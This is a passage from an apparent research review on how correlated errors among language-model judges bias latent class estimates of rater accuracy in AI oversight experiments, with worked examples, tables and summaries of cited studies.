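independent ones. On the balanced set, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten answers were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent answers. For the largest model, with 32 billion parameters and a reference answer in the prompt, ρ was 0.72. Ten answers were worth 1.34, and an unlimited number would be worth only 1.39. Neither size nor model family predicted the correlation. The study covers only small models and one kind of task, so the exact values may not hold elsewhere.

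A latent class model that assumes independence gives poor estimates from such data. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 20% of bad responses. If its answers were independent, it would accept the same bad response ten times in a row about once in ten million cases. But a judge that makes a mistake once often makes it every time. Given ten acceptances, the latent class model assigns a probability near 1 to the response being good, and so estimates a low error rate for the judge. Across the 42 combinations of language model, prompt and question set, the latent class model's 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate never contained the value computed from human labels. It also underestimated the sum of the false acceptance and false rejection rates in all 42, typically by about 31 percentage points.

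Zhang and Martinez's remedy is to draw each item's probability of being accepted by the model from a distribution around the average for good or bad responses. This adds one unknown, ρ. On the balanced set, the new 95% intervals contained the actual false acceptance rate in 90% of cases. Their average width was about 53 percentage points, up from 4, so they reflect the uncertainty better but are too wide to show much about how accurate the judge is.

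Estimating the correlation ρ also requires more answers. Only the number of yeses matters here, so N answers give N free numbers. If the answers are independent, three are enough to determine the prevalence and the two error rates. If ρ is also unknown, there are four unknowns, and four answers can leave two solutions. For example, a prevalence of 50%, a false acceptance rate of 15%, a false rejection rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.5 produce the same counts as a prevalence of 25%, a false acceptance rate of 38%, a false rejection rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.71. Zhang and Martinez prove that five answers are enough for almost all values.

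Even then, the correction is incomplete when the correlation is strong. In simulations where the two error rates added up to 25%, the estimate was still about 10 percentage points too low with ten answers per item and a correlation of 0.75. Most of the real models had a correlation close to or above 0.75 when the prompt included a reference answer.

Entering the same language model several times can make a mixed panel of people and models less accurate, as *A Comparative Study on Annotation Quality of Crowdsourcing and LLM* (Li, 2024) shows. Li added labels from language models to existing labels from crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. In one dataset, each item had ten labels from workers who had judged whether one sentence follows from another. Dawid and Skene's method recovered the correct label for 80.1% of items from the workers' labels alone, and for 82.4% when Li added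 one set of labels from Vicuna, a small open model. Li then entered Vicuna three times, at different settings for the randomness of its output. Its accuracy was 73.9% at all three settings, which suggests that its answers hardly changed. With all three sets added, the method's accuracy fell to 67.4%, lower than Vicuna's own. The most likely reason is that the method treated the agreement among three near-copies as evidence that each was reliable.

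Repeating a strong model can instead improve the labels, because it gives the model more votes. On 24 questions about Chinese vocabulary, where ChatGPT was right about 95% of the time, adding three columns of ChatGPT answers improved the labels more than adding one. But agreement among the repeated answers is not evidence that they are accurate. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues that agreement between repeated answers to one prompt measures the randomness of the output.

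Repeated answers from one model should therefore enter the table as a single column, such as the majority answer. Using different models helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that nine models provide about as much information as two independent ones.

### Studies that combine people and models

He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, had 415 crowd workers sort 3,177 segments of scientific abstracts into five categories, such as "method" and "finding". They added GPT-4 as one more worker, whose label was the majority of five runs. GPT-4 alone matched a biomedical expert's labels on 83.6% of segments, compared with 81.5% for the best combination of crowd labels. Combining GPT-4's labels with the crowd's raised the figure to 87.5%, because the crowd was better at recognising findings and GPT-4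 was better at recognising the other categories. But only 2 of the 16 pairings of a method for combining labels with a worker interface beat GPT-4 alone.

Li, like He and colleagues, wanted better labels and judged success by comparing them with an answer key. The aim of an oversight experiment is to estimate the raters' error rates, which are harder to check. Gao and colleagues came closer to this aim by estimating how often people would prefer one text generator's output to another's, while allowing for the judges' errors. Without human labels, their latent class model reduced the error in this estimate on three of six datasets, left it unchanged on one and increased it on two. On one collection of stories, the average error rose from 7.9 to 12.9 percentage points. Shared mistakes among the judges may be part of the reason, since on three of the datasets the six judges were only two models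 with three prompts each.

Human labels can anchor such a model's estimates. In *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*, Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran (2026) had two language models classify about 35,000 programmers' comments that mention AI tools. The two language models disagreed about the type of task on a third of the comments. With seven possible labels, two raters supply only 48 independent numbers to estimate 90 unknowns, so Al Mujahid and colleagues added 400 human labels. On 100 other comments, chance-corrected agreement with the human labels was 0.70 for the type of task and 0.81 for the type of help the AI gave.

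The anchor did not remove every discrepancy. Fixing bugs accounts for 26 of the 500 comments labelled by hand, or about 5%, but only 1.4% of the comments in the final dataset. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone, so the combined labels probably miss many bug-fixing comments.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compares a model with human annotators without estimating the accuracy of either. It leaves out one annotator at a time and tests whether the model agrees with the remaining annotators at least as well as that person did. The test needs at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 items. Passing can justify replacing an annotator with the model, but a model that shares the group's misconceptions would pass easily.

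No published study appears to fit an expert, an AI-assisted overseer and a model judge together in one latent class model. Zhang and Martinez suggest future work that treats human labels as a second imperfect measurement. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct a judge's measured error rates for mistakes in the human labels, if the judge and the human err independently. In the running example, the judge agrees with the expert on 78% of items, and the correction would recover its true accuracy of 85%. But the researcher must already know that the expert is 90% accurate, which is one of the things an oversight experiment needs to find out.

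*EduPanel* (2026) has all the necessary kinds of rating. Twelve experts rated teaching videos first unaided and then after seeing an AI judge's scores, some of which the researchers had falsified. The study scores the experts against a key that a researcher settled after reading both their ratings and the AI's comments, so the key is not independent of them. The same people gave the unaided and assisted ratings, so a latent class model could not treat those two sets as independent either.

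The data of He and colleagues would be easier to reuse because the biomedical expert, a doctoral student in informatics and GPT-4 each labelled all 3,177 segments. The student matched the expert on 85.9% of them. A three-rater model that treats the expert as fallible could be fitted to these data without collecting new labels. The student would stand in for the overseer, but worked without an AI assistant.

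## How often different models make the same mistakes

Ten answers from one model carry little more information than one answer. Answers from ten different models carry more, but much less than answers from ten independent raters would, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. Researchers measure this overlap in errors in three ways.

### Three measures of overlap

The simplest measure is how often two models choose the same wrong option on questions they both miss. If they picked at random among the three wrong options on a four-option question, they would agree a third of the time. The measure needs questions with at least three options, because two models that both miss a two-option question always agree.

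Error correlation, or phi, ignores which wrong option the models chose and looks at whether they miss the same questions. Write a 1 for each question a model gets wrong and a 0 for each it gets right. Phi is the ordinary correlation between two models' lists. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂, and they both miss a share b of the questions, then

phi = (b − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂)).

The numerator of phi is the share of questions both judges get wrong, minus the share expected if their errors were independent. Two judges that are each wrong 15% of the time would both be wrong on about 2% of questions if their errors were independent, and on about 7% with a phi of 0.391.

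The effective number of raters turns the average phi of a panel of k judges into a count:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean phi).

Zhang and Martinez's formula for repeated answers has the same form. For nine judges with a mean phi of 0.391, it gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18, so the average of the nine judges' records varies as much as the average of about two independent records. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

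The effective number depends only on the correlations between pairs of judges, which don't determine how often all the judges on a panel are wrong together. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 20% of questions, and every pair has a phi of 0.25. Any two of them are then both wrong on 8% of questions. All three could be wrong on the same 8%, or they might never all be wrong on the same question. The effective number is 2 in both cases. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that this ambiguity exists for any panel of three or more, so researchers who want to know how often a unanimous panel is wrong have to measure it directly.

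### Hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions

The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used answers that two leaderboards, or public rankings of models, had already collected. Stanford's Helm leaderboard supplied 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions. The leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face supplied 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, most with ten options.

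On Helm, the average pair of models chose the same wrong option on 60% of the questions both missed, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. On the Hugging Face questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Almost every pair agreed more often than random choice would predict.

That baseline is too low, because question writers make some wrong options more tempting than others. If one wrong option attracts 60% of mistakes and the other two attract 20% each, two models choosing independently would agree 44% of the time. Some of the excess agreement therefore comes from the questions, not from similarity between the models.

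Kim and colleagues then used regression to estimate which features of a pair of models are associated with higher agreement. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Feature of the pair | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +2.2 | +6.6 |
| Same base architecture | no data | +7.6 |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +13.5 | +5.0 |

On Helm, more accurate models tend to make the same mistakes, and accuracy matters far more than whether the models come from the same company. This is a problem when choosing model judges, since the most accurate models are the obvious candidates. Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee different mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that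 the two are related.

The same study also scored models using another model's answers as the key. On Helm, each of these judges gave inflated scores to models less accurate than itself. If the judge's mistakes were independent of the other models' mistakes, they would lower scores, so the inflation means that a model shared more wrong answers with the judge than it had correct answers that the judge marked wrong. The inflation was often greatest for models from the judge's own company. Models more accurate than the judge received scores that were too low.

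### Nine judges worth about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, by Guneet Kohli, reports phi directly. Its nine judges, from seven model families, were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the paper counted the majority's label as correct.

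The judges' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%. Phi ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 across pairs and averaged 0.391, which gives the effective number of 2.18 calculated above. All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. They all gave the same wrong answer on 29 of the 51 and split between the two wrong answers on the other 22. The judges were unanimous on 319 items in total, so their error rate when unanimous was 9.1%, compared with about 0.02% under independence.

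Because the judges made so many of the same mistakes, voting hardly helped. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In a simulation where judges with the same error rates made their mistakes independently, voting was right on about 94%. Dawid and Skene's method was right on 70.7% of items, slightly fewer than the majority vote. On three other datasets, it ranged from 0.1 percentage points worse than the majority vote to 0.8 points better.

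Phi can be high even when judges' errors are conditionally independent, because all the judges might be worse at recognising contradictions than implications. But in Kohli's data, phi remained high when the true answer was held fixed, at 0.47 among implications and 0.48 among contradictions. The effective number of 2.40 for the remaining items implies a phi of about 0.34.

The results barely changed with the wording of the prompt, the order of the labels or the randomness of the output. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the mean phi to 0.456 and lowered the effective number to 1.94. High accuracy did not make the judges more independent on a separate set of 1,000 questions about which of two responses was better, where the majority was right 93% of the time and phi was 0.44.

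For comparison, Kohli estimates that panels of people are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent raters, depending on the dataset. Kohli simulated these panels by drawing ten labels per item at random from the pool of 100 and treating the annotators as interchangeable, so the comparison can't be used to tell whether particular people share habits. The answer key also favours people, because it is the majority view of the same annotators. If most of them make the same mistake, that mistake becomes the correct answer and every model that avoids it is marked wrong. The gap between people and models may be real, but these figures are weak evidence of its size, or of how strongly experts' errors are correlated.

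### Newer models

Kim and colleagues tested models from early 2025 or before, and Kohli tested models from 2025 or before. Chen tested up to 67 models in the first half of 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last column applies the formula above to a panel of nine.

| Questions | Models | Mean phi | Nine judges are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 52 | 0.25 | 3.0 |
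| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 15 | 0.38 | 2.2 |
| MATH-500, mathematics problems without answer options | 67 | 0.53 | 1.7 |

The larger pools behind these averages mix strong models with small and older ones, and the GPQA figure leaves out the newest reasoning models because their answers were incomplete. Still, a phi between 0.25 and 0.53 is close to what Kohli found, so the overlap in mistakes has not disappeared. Chen's figures also show that using different models is better than asking one model repeatedly. On MMLU-Pro, repeated answers from the best model had a correlation of 0.80, while answers from six different models of similar accuracy had a correlation of 0.42.

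How often models all miss the same question depends heavily on whether the question comes with answer options. Chen gave models 79 GPQA questions with the four options and again without them. With options, there was no question that every model missed. Without options, every model missed the same 10. Lucky guesses among four options make joint failures less common, so oversight experiments with open-ended answers should have more of them. Part of the increase could come from the grading, because a panel of five language models marked the open-ended answers and may have made shared mistakes.

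GPQA Diamond also provides a check on Kim and colleagues' baseline. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions. Models often prefer certain answer letters, so Ding calculated how often each pair would agree by chance given those preferences.

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both missed | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
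| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 50% | 27% |

Letter preferences don't explain the agreement for the first two models. The result for Opus could be due to chance, and all three samples are tiny. This baseline also doesn't account for tempting wrong options.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which covers the most recent judges, compares GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Jev, a grading model that returns probabilities and writes no text. On the items where Jev was most confident but disagreed with the human label, the three language models gave the same answer as Jev 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same three companies also made these errors.

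The 96.0% figure probably overstates the overlap across all items. A human label is more likely than usual to be wrong when it contradicts a very confident grader. Differences between how models and people grade could also add to the measured overlap, since Jev and all three language models gave lower ratings than people on six of the seven datasets with rating scales. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge both possibilities.

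### Forecasting errors

Models' errors seem to overlap even more in forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between the errors of each pair of models were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference.

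These figures aren't comparable with phi. Spiro defines the error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. All three models face the same outcome, so their errors share whatever part of it nobody could have predicted. For example, suppose two forecasters predict the same events, each of which has a 30% chance of happening, and their forecasts are independently off by about ten percentage points. Their errors would have a correlation of about 0.95, even though they share no misconceptions.

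Some of the models' shared error was avoidable, because the site's human forecasters had an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models. But the correlation doesn't separate avoidable mistakes from bad luck. Spiro also found that, before ChatGPT's release, the models and the human forecasters overestimated similar topics, with a correlation of 0.87. The models may have learned human biases from their training data, but this correlation is based on only five topics, and the forecasts of people and models were again measured against the same outcomes.

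### How wrong answer keys create correlation

In all the studies of question-answering, an error means a disagreement with the answer key. If the key is wrong, every model that answers correctly appears to make the same mistake. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark on the running time and memory use of code, describes a wrong label as "wrong for every model at once". Judges' errors will therefore seem correlated even if they are independent.

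Suppose two independent judges answer two-option questions, each with a true error rate of 15%, and 5% of the keys are wrong. Where the key is right, both judges are wrong 2.25% of the time. Where the key is wrong, both appear wrong whenever both are right, which happens 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of the time. Over all the questions, both appear wrong on

0.95 × 0.0225 + 0.05 × 0.7225 = 5.75%.

Each judge's apparent error rate is 0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85 = 18.5%, so independence would predict 0.185² = 3.42% joint errors. Therefore

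phi = (0.0575 − 0.0342) / (0.185 × 0.815) = 0.15.

The same 5% of wrong keys has a much larger effect on more accurate judges, because wrong keys make up more of their apparent mistakes:

| True error rate | Apparent phi | Nine independent judges seem to be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.03 | 7.0 |
| 15% | 0.15 | 4.0 |
| 5% | 0.45 | 2.0 |

Nine excellent, independent judges could therefore look like two. Wrong answer keys also raise the measured agreement between judges when both are marked wrong. On four-option questions with 5% wrong keys, two independent judges who are both marked wrong would have chosen the same option 43% of the time if each is 70% accurate, and 65% of the time if each is 85% accurate. This effect could explain some of Kim and colleagues' finding that accurate models share more errors, but their regression can't measure how much.

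In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) examined 37 models' answers to the more than 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer that was marked wrong by the key. For six of those questions, either the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* finds that later benchmarks copy faulty MMLU-Pro keys unchanged, so models may appear to share mistakes on several benchmarks because of the same faulty keys.

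Wrong answer keys matter more as models improve. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review questions on which GPT-5.6-Sol was marked wrong on every attempt. On three benchmarks built from public exercises and exams, only 4 of the 152 apparent failures were the model's fault. In many of the others, a grading program had failed to recognise a correct formula written differently, which can't happen with multiple-choice questions. But on one of the three benchmarks, 18 of 22 apparent failures came from faulty questions or keys. Faults are concentrated in questions that a very strong model always seems to miss, so these proportions don't apply to the benchmarks as a whole.

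Wrong keys are unlikely to explain all the overlap. If Kohli's judges were independent, about a fifth of the keys would have to be wrong to produce a phi of 0.391, which is a lot. Some keys are certainly debatable, since an average of 35% of the human annotators had chosen the panel's answer on the 51 items that all nine judges missed. But the keys are more trustworthy on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, and there the effective number of judges rose only to 2.67, which implies a phi of about 0.30.

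Simple factual statements provide another test, because their answer keys are almost never wrong. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) asked 15 freely downloadable models to judge claims such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two". The average correlation between the models' errors on this kind of claim was still 0.28.

A human answer key can also hide shared mistakes. When models share a misconception with the person who wrote the key, all of these studies score the wrong answers as correct, so phi comes out too low. For the same reason, the studies can't show how often models repeat experts' mistakes.

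### Possible causes

Models could make the same mistakes because they learned from the same text, because developers use similar training methods, or because some questions are hard for everyone. A natural first test is to compare models from the same company with models from different companies. This test can't separate the first two causes, because a company's models usually share both data and methods.

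Judges from the same company share errors only slightly more than judges from different companies. In Kohli's panel, phi was 0.047 higher for same-family pairs than for other pairs, though there were only two same-family pairs, one from OpenAI and one from Meta. The three most strongly correlated pairs were all from different companies, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven were worth 1.93 independent raters, slightly fewer than the average for panels of seven. In Chen's newer data, phi was higher for same-family pairs by 0.02 on MMLU-Pro and by 0.07 on an easier mix of questions.

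Gorbett and colleagues found a larger difference in correlation but little practical benefit. They used probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between the probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of probe it rose slightly. Rearranging the formula for phi shows why:

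b = e₁e₂ + phi × √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂)).

Correlation (phi) affects only the second term, which made up roughly half of the joint errors. A less accurate partner model raises the first term, which can cancel the benefit of a lower phi.

Most of the overlap must therefore come from something that models from different companies share, or from the questions and answer keys. Developers all train on large parts of the public internet, and most then refine their models using human ratings of the output. Spiro suggests both as explanations, along with the models' similar internal design, but says the forecasting data can't separate their effects. None of these studies trained models that differ in only one of these respects, which would be necessary to separate them.

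The limited evidence on why models make the same mistakes is mixed. In Bradley's data, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 made unusual mistakes, perhaps because its developers had trained it further on computer code, which would fit an explanation based on training data. But the mistakes of Llama 3 70B Instruct also differed from those of every other model, including the closely related Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Kohli's experiment shows that instructing models to reason step by step raised the correlation. Kohli attributes this to shared habits of reasoning, but the experiment doesn't show where those habits come from.

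Kohli tested more directly whether item difficulty explains the shared mistakes. He sorted the items into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed, then shuffled each judge's right-or-wrong record within each group. Shuffling preserves the tendency to miss harder items but removes any other link between judges. Mean phi fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so difficulty measured this way accounts for only a small part of the overlap.

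However, human disagreement is an imperfect guide to which questions are hard for a language model. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that difficulty is defined only relative to a particular set of models and questions. A researcher with a small set of models could label every question that all of them miss "difficult" and conclude that no unexplained correlation remains. Whether a correlation looks excessive therefore depends on the baseline.

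Conditional independence fails in either case, but the cause affects which raters' errors are correlated. Questions that are hard for everyone will make the expert, the overseer and the model judges fail together. When models pick up a mistake from their training methods, people's errors may be unrelated to the models'. Kohli's shuffling test suggests that much of the overlap is of this second kind, at least on short language problems that need no specialist knowledge. Expert-level questions could be different, because specialists and models can both learn the same misconception from textbooks.

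## What correlated model judges do to the accuracy estimates

When two model judges make the same mistakes, a latent class model that assumes independent errors overestimates their accuracy and underestimates the accuracy of anyone who disagrees with them. The three-rater formula gives the size of this effect.

### One expert and two model judges

Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time, two model judges are each right 85% of the time, and the expert's errors are independent of the judges' errors. On the scale r = 2 × accuracy − 1, the expert has 0.8 and each judge has 0.7. The expert agrees with each judge on 78% of items, and c, the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements, is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

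For the two judges, independence would give c = 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Correlated errors add phi times the variance of a judge's right-or-wrong record. A record of +1s and −1s that averages r has a variance of 1 − r², so

c = r² + phi × (1 − r²).

At a phi of 0.39, the average in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, c is 0.49 + 0.39 × 0.51 = 0.69. The judges now agree on 84% of items instead of 74.5%. Putting the three values of c into the three-rater formula gives

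expert: r² = 0.56 × 0.56 / 0.69 = 0.455, so r = 0.675 and the estimated accuracy is 84%,

each judge: r² = 0.56 × 0.69 / 0.56 = 0.69, so r = 0.83 and the estimated accuracy is 91.5%.

The expert's estimated accuracy falls by about six points and each judge's rises by six and a half, so the judges now appear more accurate than the expert. More questions would not help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data. The three-rater model still fits perfectly despite these errors.

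The same calculation for other values of phi shows how little correlation it takes to reverse the ranking:

| Phi between the judges | Estimate for the expert (truth: 90%) | Estimate for each judge (truth: 85%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 85% |
| 0.14 | 87% | 87% |
| 0.25 | 86% | 89% |
| 0.39 | 84% | 91.5% |
| 0.53 | 82% | 94% |
| 1 | 78% | 100% |

The order changes at a phi of about 0.14. Most measured values for language models are well above that, though wrong answer keys inflate some of them. In the last row, the two judges are copies of each other. The formula then estimates their accuracy at 100% and the expert's at 78%, which is how often the expert agrees with them.

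### Adding the overseer

An oversight experiment also has an overseer, who in this example is 80% accurate and makes errors independently of the other raters. With the expert, the overseer and one judge, the formula gives the correct accuracy for all three. Adding a second judge introduces the only correlation between raters' errors, which is between the two judges.

Four raters form six pairs. If every error were independent, three values of r (one for the expert, one for the overseer and one shared by the two judges) would reproduce all six values of c. When the judges' errors are correlated, no three values of r can do this, so a researcher might choose the three that minimise the sum of the squared differences between the reproduced and actual values of c. These correspond to accuracies of about 86% for the expert, 78% for the overseer and 90% for each judge.

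| Pair | Actual agreement | Agreement in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and overseer | 74% | 70.5% |
| Expert and either judge | 78% | 79% |
| Overseer and either judge | 71% | 73% |
| The two judges | 84% | 82% |

The fit spreads the error across the pairs of raters. It understates how often the judges agree with each other and how often the two people agree, and it overstates how often people agree with judges. Other fitting methods weight the pairs differently and would give somewhat different estimates.

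The largest mismatch, 3.5 points for the expert and the overseer, could be a warning sign, but a gap of that size would often arise by chance because an agreement rate on 200 questions has a standard error of about three points. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* makes the more general point that, with few tests, measures of fit may not distinguish models that assume different kinds of dependence.

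Even so, these estimates are better than those from using the expert as the answer key, which gives the overseer 74% and assumes the expert is perfect. The four-rater fit gives the overseer 78% and the expert 86%. But adding the second judge still made the estimates worse, because the three-rater fit was exactly right. Adding more judges with the same correlation makes them worse still. With five judges, the least-squares estimates are about 85% for the expert, 77% for the overseer and 91% for each judge.

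### Rare positives

These examples treat positive and negative items alike. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, simulated the more general case, with separate rates for misses and false alarms. In each simulation, Torrance generated 2,000 people and three raters' verdicts on them, then fitted a latent class model that assumed independence. Torrance ran the simulation at least 30 times for each setting and averaged the estimates.

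One setting in Torrance's simulation closely resembles an expert with two mediocre judges. Two raters with correlated errors each miss 25% of positives and wrongly flag 25% of negatives. The third rater misses 10% of positives and wrongly flags 10% of negatives, and its errors are uncorrelated with those of the other two. Torrance expresses the correlation as a proportion of the maximum that the simulation's formulas allow. In this setting the maximum is a phi of 0.20 and half the maximum is 0.10, both lower than the averages for language models.

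With 40% of people positive, the average estimates were:

| | Truth | Phi 0.10 | Phi 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated raters, misses | 25% | 21% | 17% |
| Correlated raters, false alarms | 25% | 22% | 19% |
| Third rater, misses | 10% | 17% | 21% |
| Third rater, false alarms | 10% | 14% | 17% |
| Prevalence | 40% | 40% | 41% |

At a phi of 0.20, the three raters look about equally accurate, although one makes far fewer mistakes than the others. The three-rater formula predicts almost the same result, with an error rate of 18% for all three.

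With only 5% of people positive, the results were much worse:

| | Truth | Phi 0.10 | Phi 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated raters, misses | 25% | 1% | 0% |
| Correlated raters, false alarms | 25% | 23% | 21% |
| Third rater, misses | 10% | 36% | 46% |
| Third rater, false alarms | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| Prevalence | 5% | 6% | 9% |

The best rater now appears to miss nearly half of all positives, and the two worse raters appear to miss none.

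When prevalence is low, correlation between two raters adds more shared false positives relative to the number of real positives. At 5% prevalence, 2,000 people include 100 positives and 1,900 negatives, and a phi of 0.20 adds about 71 people whom both raters wrongly call positive. At 40% prevalence, the 2,000 include 800 positives, and the same phi adds only 45.

In the low-prevalence case, both correlated raters say yes for about 250 people, of whom 190 are negative. The third rater says no for 150 of the 250 and is right about 95% of the time when it does. But the model is fitted only to the raters' answers, and it classes many of these 150 people as positive because two raters said yes and only one said no. This raises the prevalence estimate and counts many of the third rater's correct answers as misses. The third rater's estimated false-alarm rate barely changes because it is calculated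 from a much larger number of negatives.

The correlation also makes the wrong estimate look more precise. At 5% prevalence with independent errors, the estimate of the third rater's miss rate had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across simulations. When the errors were correlated at a phi of 0.20, it was 5 points. A researcher who repeated the experiment would keep getting a figure near 46%, and could easily mistake that consistency for accuracy.

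The estimates are no better when raters miss few positives but raise many false alarms. In another of Torrance's settings, all three raters missed 10% of positives and raised false alarms on 25% of negatives. Two of the raters had correlated false alarms (phi = 0.25) but independent misses. The true prevalence was 5%, but the model estimated 11%. It also estimated that the third rater missed 41% of positives and that the other two missed almost none. Torrance calls low prevalence combined with frequent false alarms the most dangerous situation for these models and notes that it is typical of medical screening.

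It could also be typical of searches for flaws in AI-written code, where most programs are sound. If two model judges object to the same harmless programs, an expert who correctly passes them will seem to have overlooked flaws. Language models sometimes share false alarms about a less common category. In Kohli's data, only 16.5% of the sentence pairs were contradictions, but wrong answers of "contradiction" made up 51% of the errors on items that all nine judges got wrong.

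Torrance also ran versions with four raters, in which a second accurate, independent rater joined the first. At 5% prevalence and maximum correlation, the estimated misses for these two raters were about 14% each, instead of 46%. Some of the improvement is real, because two accurate raters can back each other up. But the maximum correlation is also much smaller with four raters, a phi of 0.04 instead of 0.20, and Torrance acknowledges that the comparison might come out differently at equal absolute levels of dependence. In the least-squares example, which keeps phi at 0.39, adding the overseer as a fourth rater moved the expert's estimate only from 84% to 86%, which suggests that a fourth rater helps much less.

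### When the panel outvotes the people

Model judges cost little to run, so a researcher could add ten or a hundred of them. Suppose expectation–maximisation starts from the correct accuracies and weighs the votes on a single two-option question. A vote from a judge that is 85% accurate multiplies the odds that its answer is correct by 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7. The expert's vote multiplies the odds by 9 and the overseer's by 4.

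If the two people choose one answer and two judges choose the other, the answers get nearly equal weights, 36 for the people's and 32 for the judges'. If five judges oppose the two people, the judges' answer gets a weight of about 5,800 against 36, and the procedure gives it a probability of 99.4%. It then records nearly a full mistake each for the expert and the overseer. On the next pass, it gives the judges more weight and the people less.

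That verdict would be correct if the five judges' errors were independent, because five such judges would all be wrong on fewer than one question in 10,000. Judges that share mistakes are unanimously wrong far more often. As the panel grows, the inferred "true answer" to each question approaches the models' consensus, and the accuracy estimates for the two people become their rates of agreement with that consensus.

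Suppose the consensus is right 85% of the time, no more often than a single judge, and the expert's and overseer's errors are independent of it. The expert then scores 78% and the overseer 71%, which is how often each agrees with a single judge.

The 71% estimate for the overseer is lower than the 74% from using the expert as the key. The large panel has brought back the original problem of an imperfect answer key, and this key is less accurate than the expert. The consensus might be better than a single judge, but Kohli's nine-judge majority was only 0.2 points more accurate than its best member.

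The same thing happens to a lesser degree with one expert and two judges. The figures are exactly what would result if each judge were a noisy copy of a hidden consensus that is right 92% of the time. The estimated accuracies, 84% for the expert and 91.5% for each judge, are their rates of agreement with that consensus.

Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, prove that a panel made up only of such models cannot reveal the problem. They study AI agents that screen documents or papers before a human assesses them. The agents' outputs depend on the truth only through a shared representation of each item, which corresponds to the hidden consensus. Changing how well that representation matches the truth does not change the distribution of outputs, so no statistic calculated from the outputs can distinguish a right consensus from a wrong one, however many agents there are. Methods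 like Dawid and Skene's recover error rates relative to the shared representation, and the outputs cannot be used to test whether that representation matches the truth.

The agreement between the expert and the overseer is evidence against this conclusion, because their knowledge of the truth does not come from the models. If the consensus were the truth and the expert and overseer were right 78% and 71% of the time, they would agree on about 62% of questions. They actually agree on 74%, which suggests that they know something the consensus doesn't reflect. But with ten judges, they are only one of 66 pairs, so a procedure that fits all the pairs at once will give their agreement little weight.

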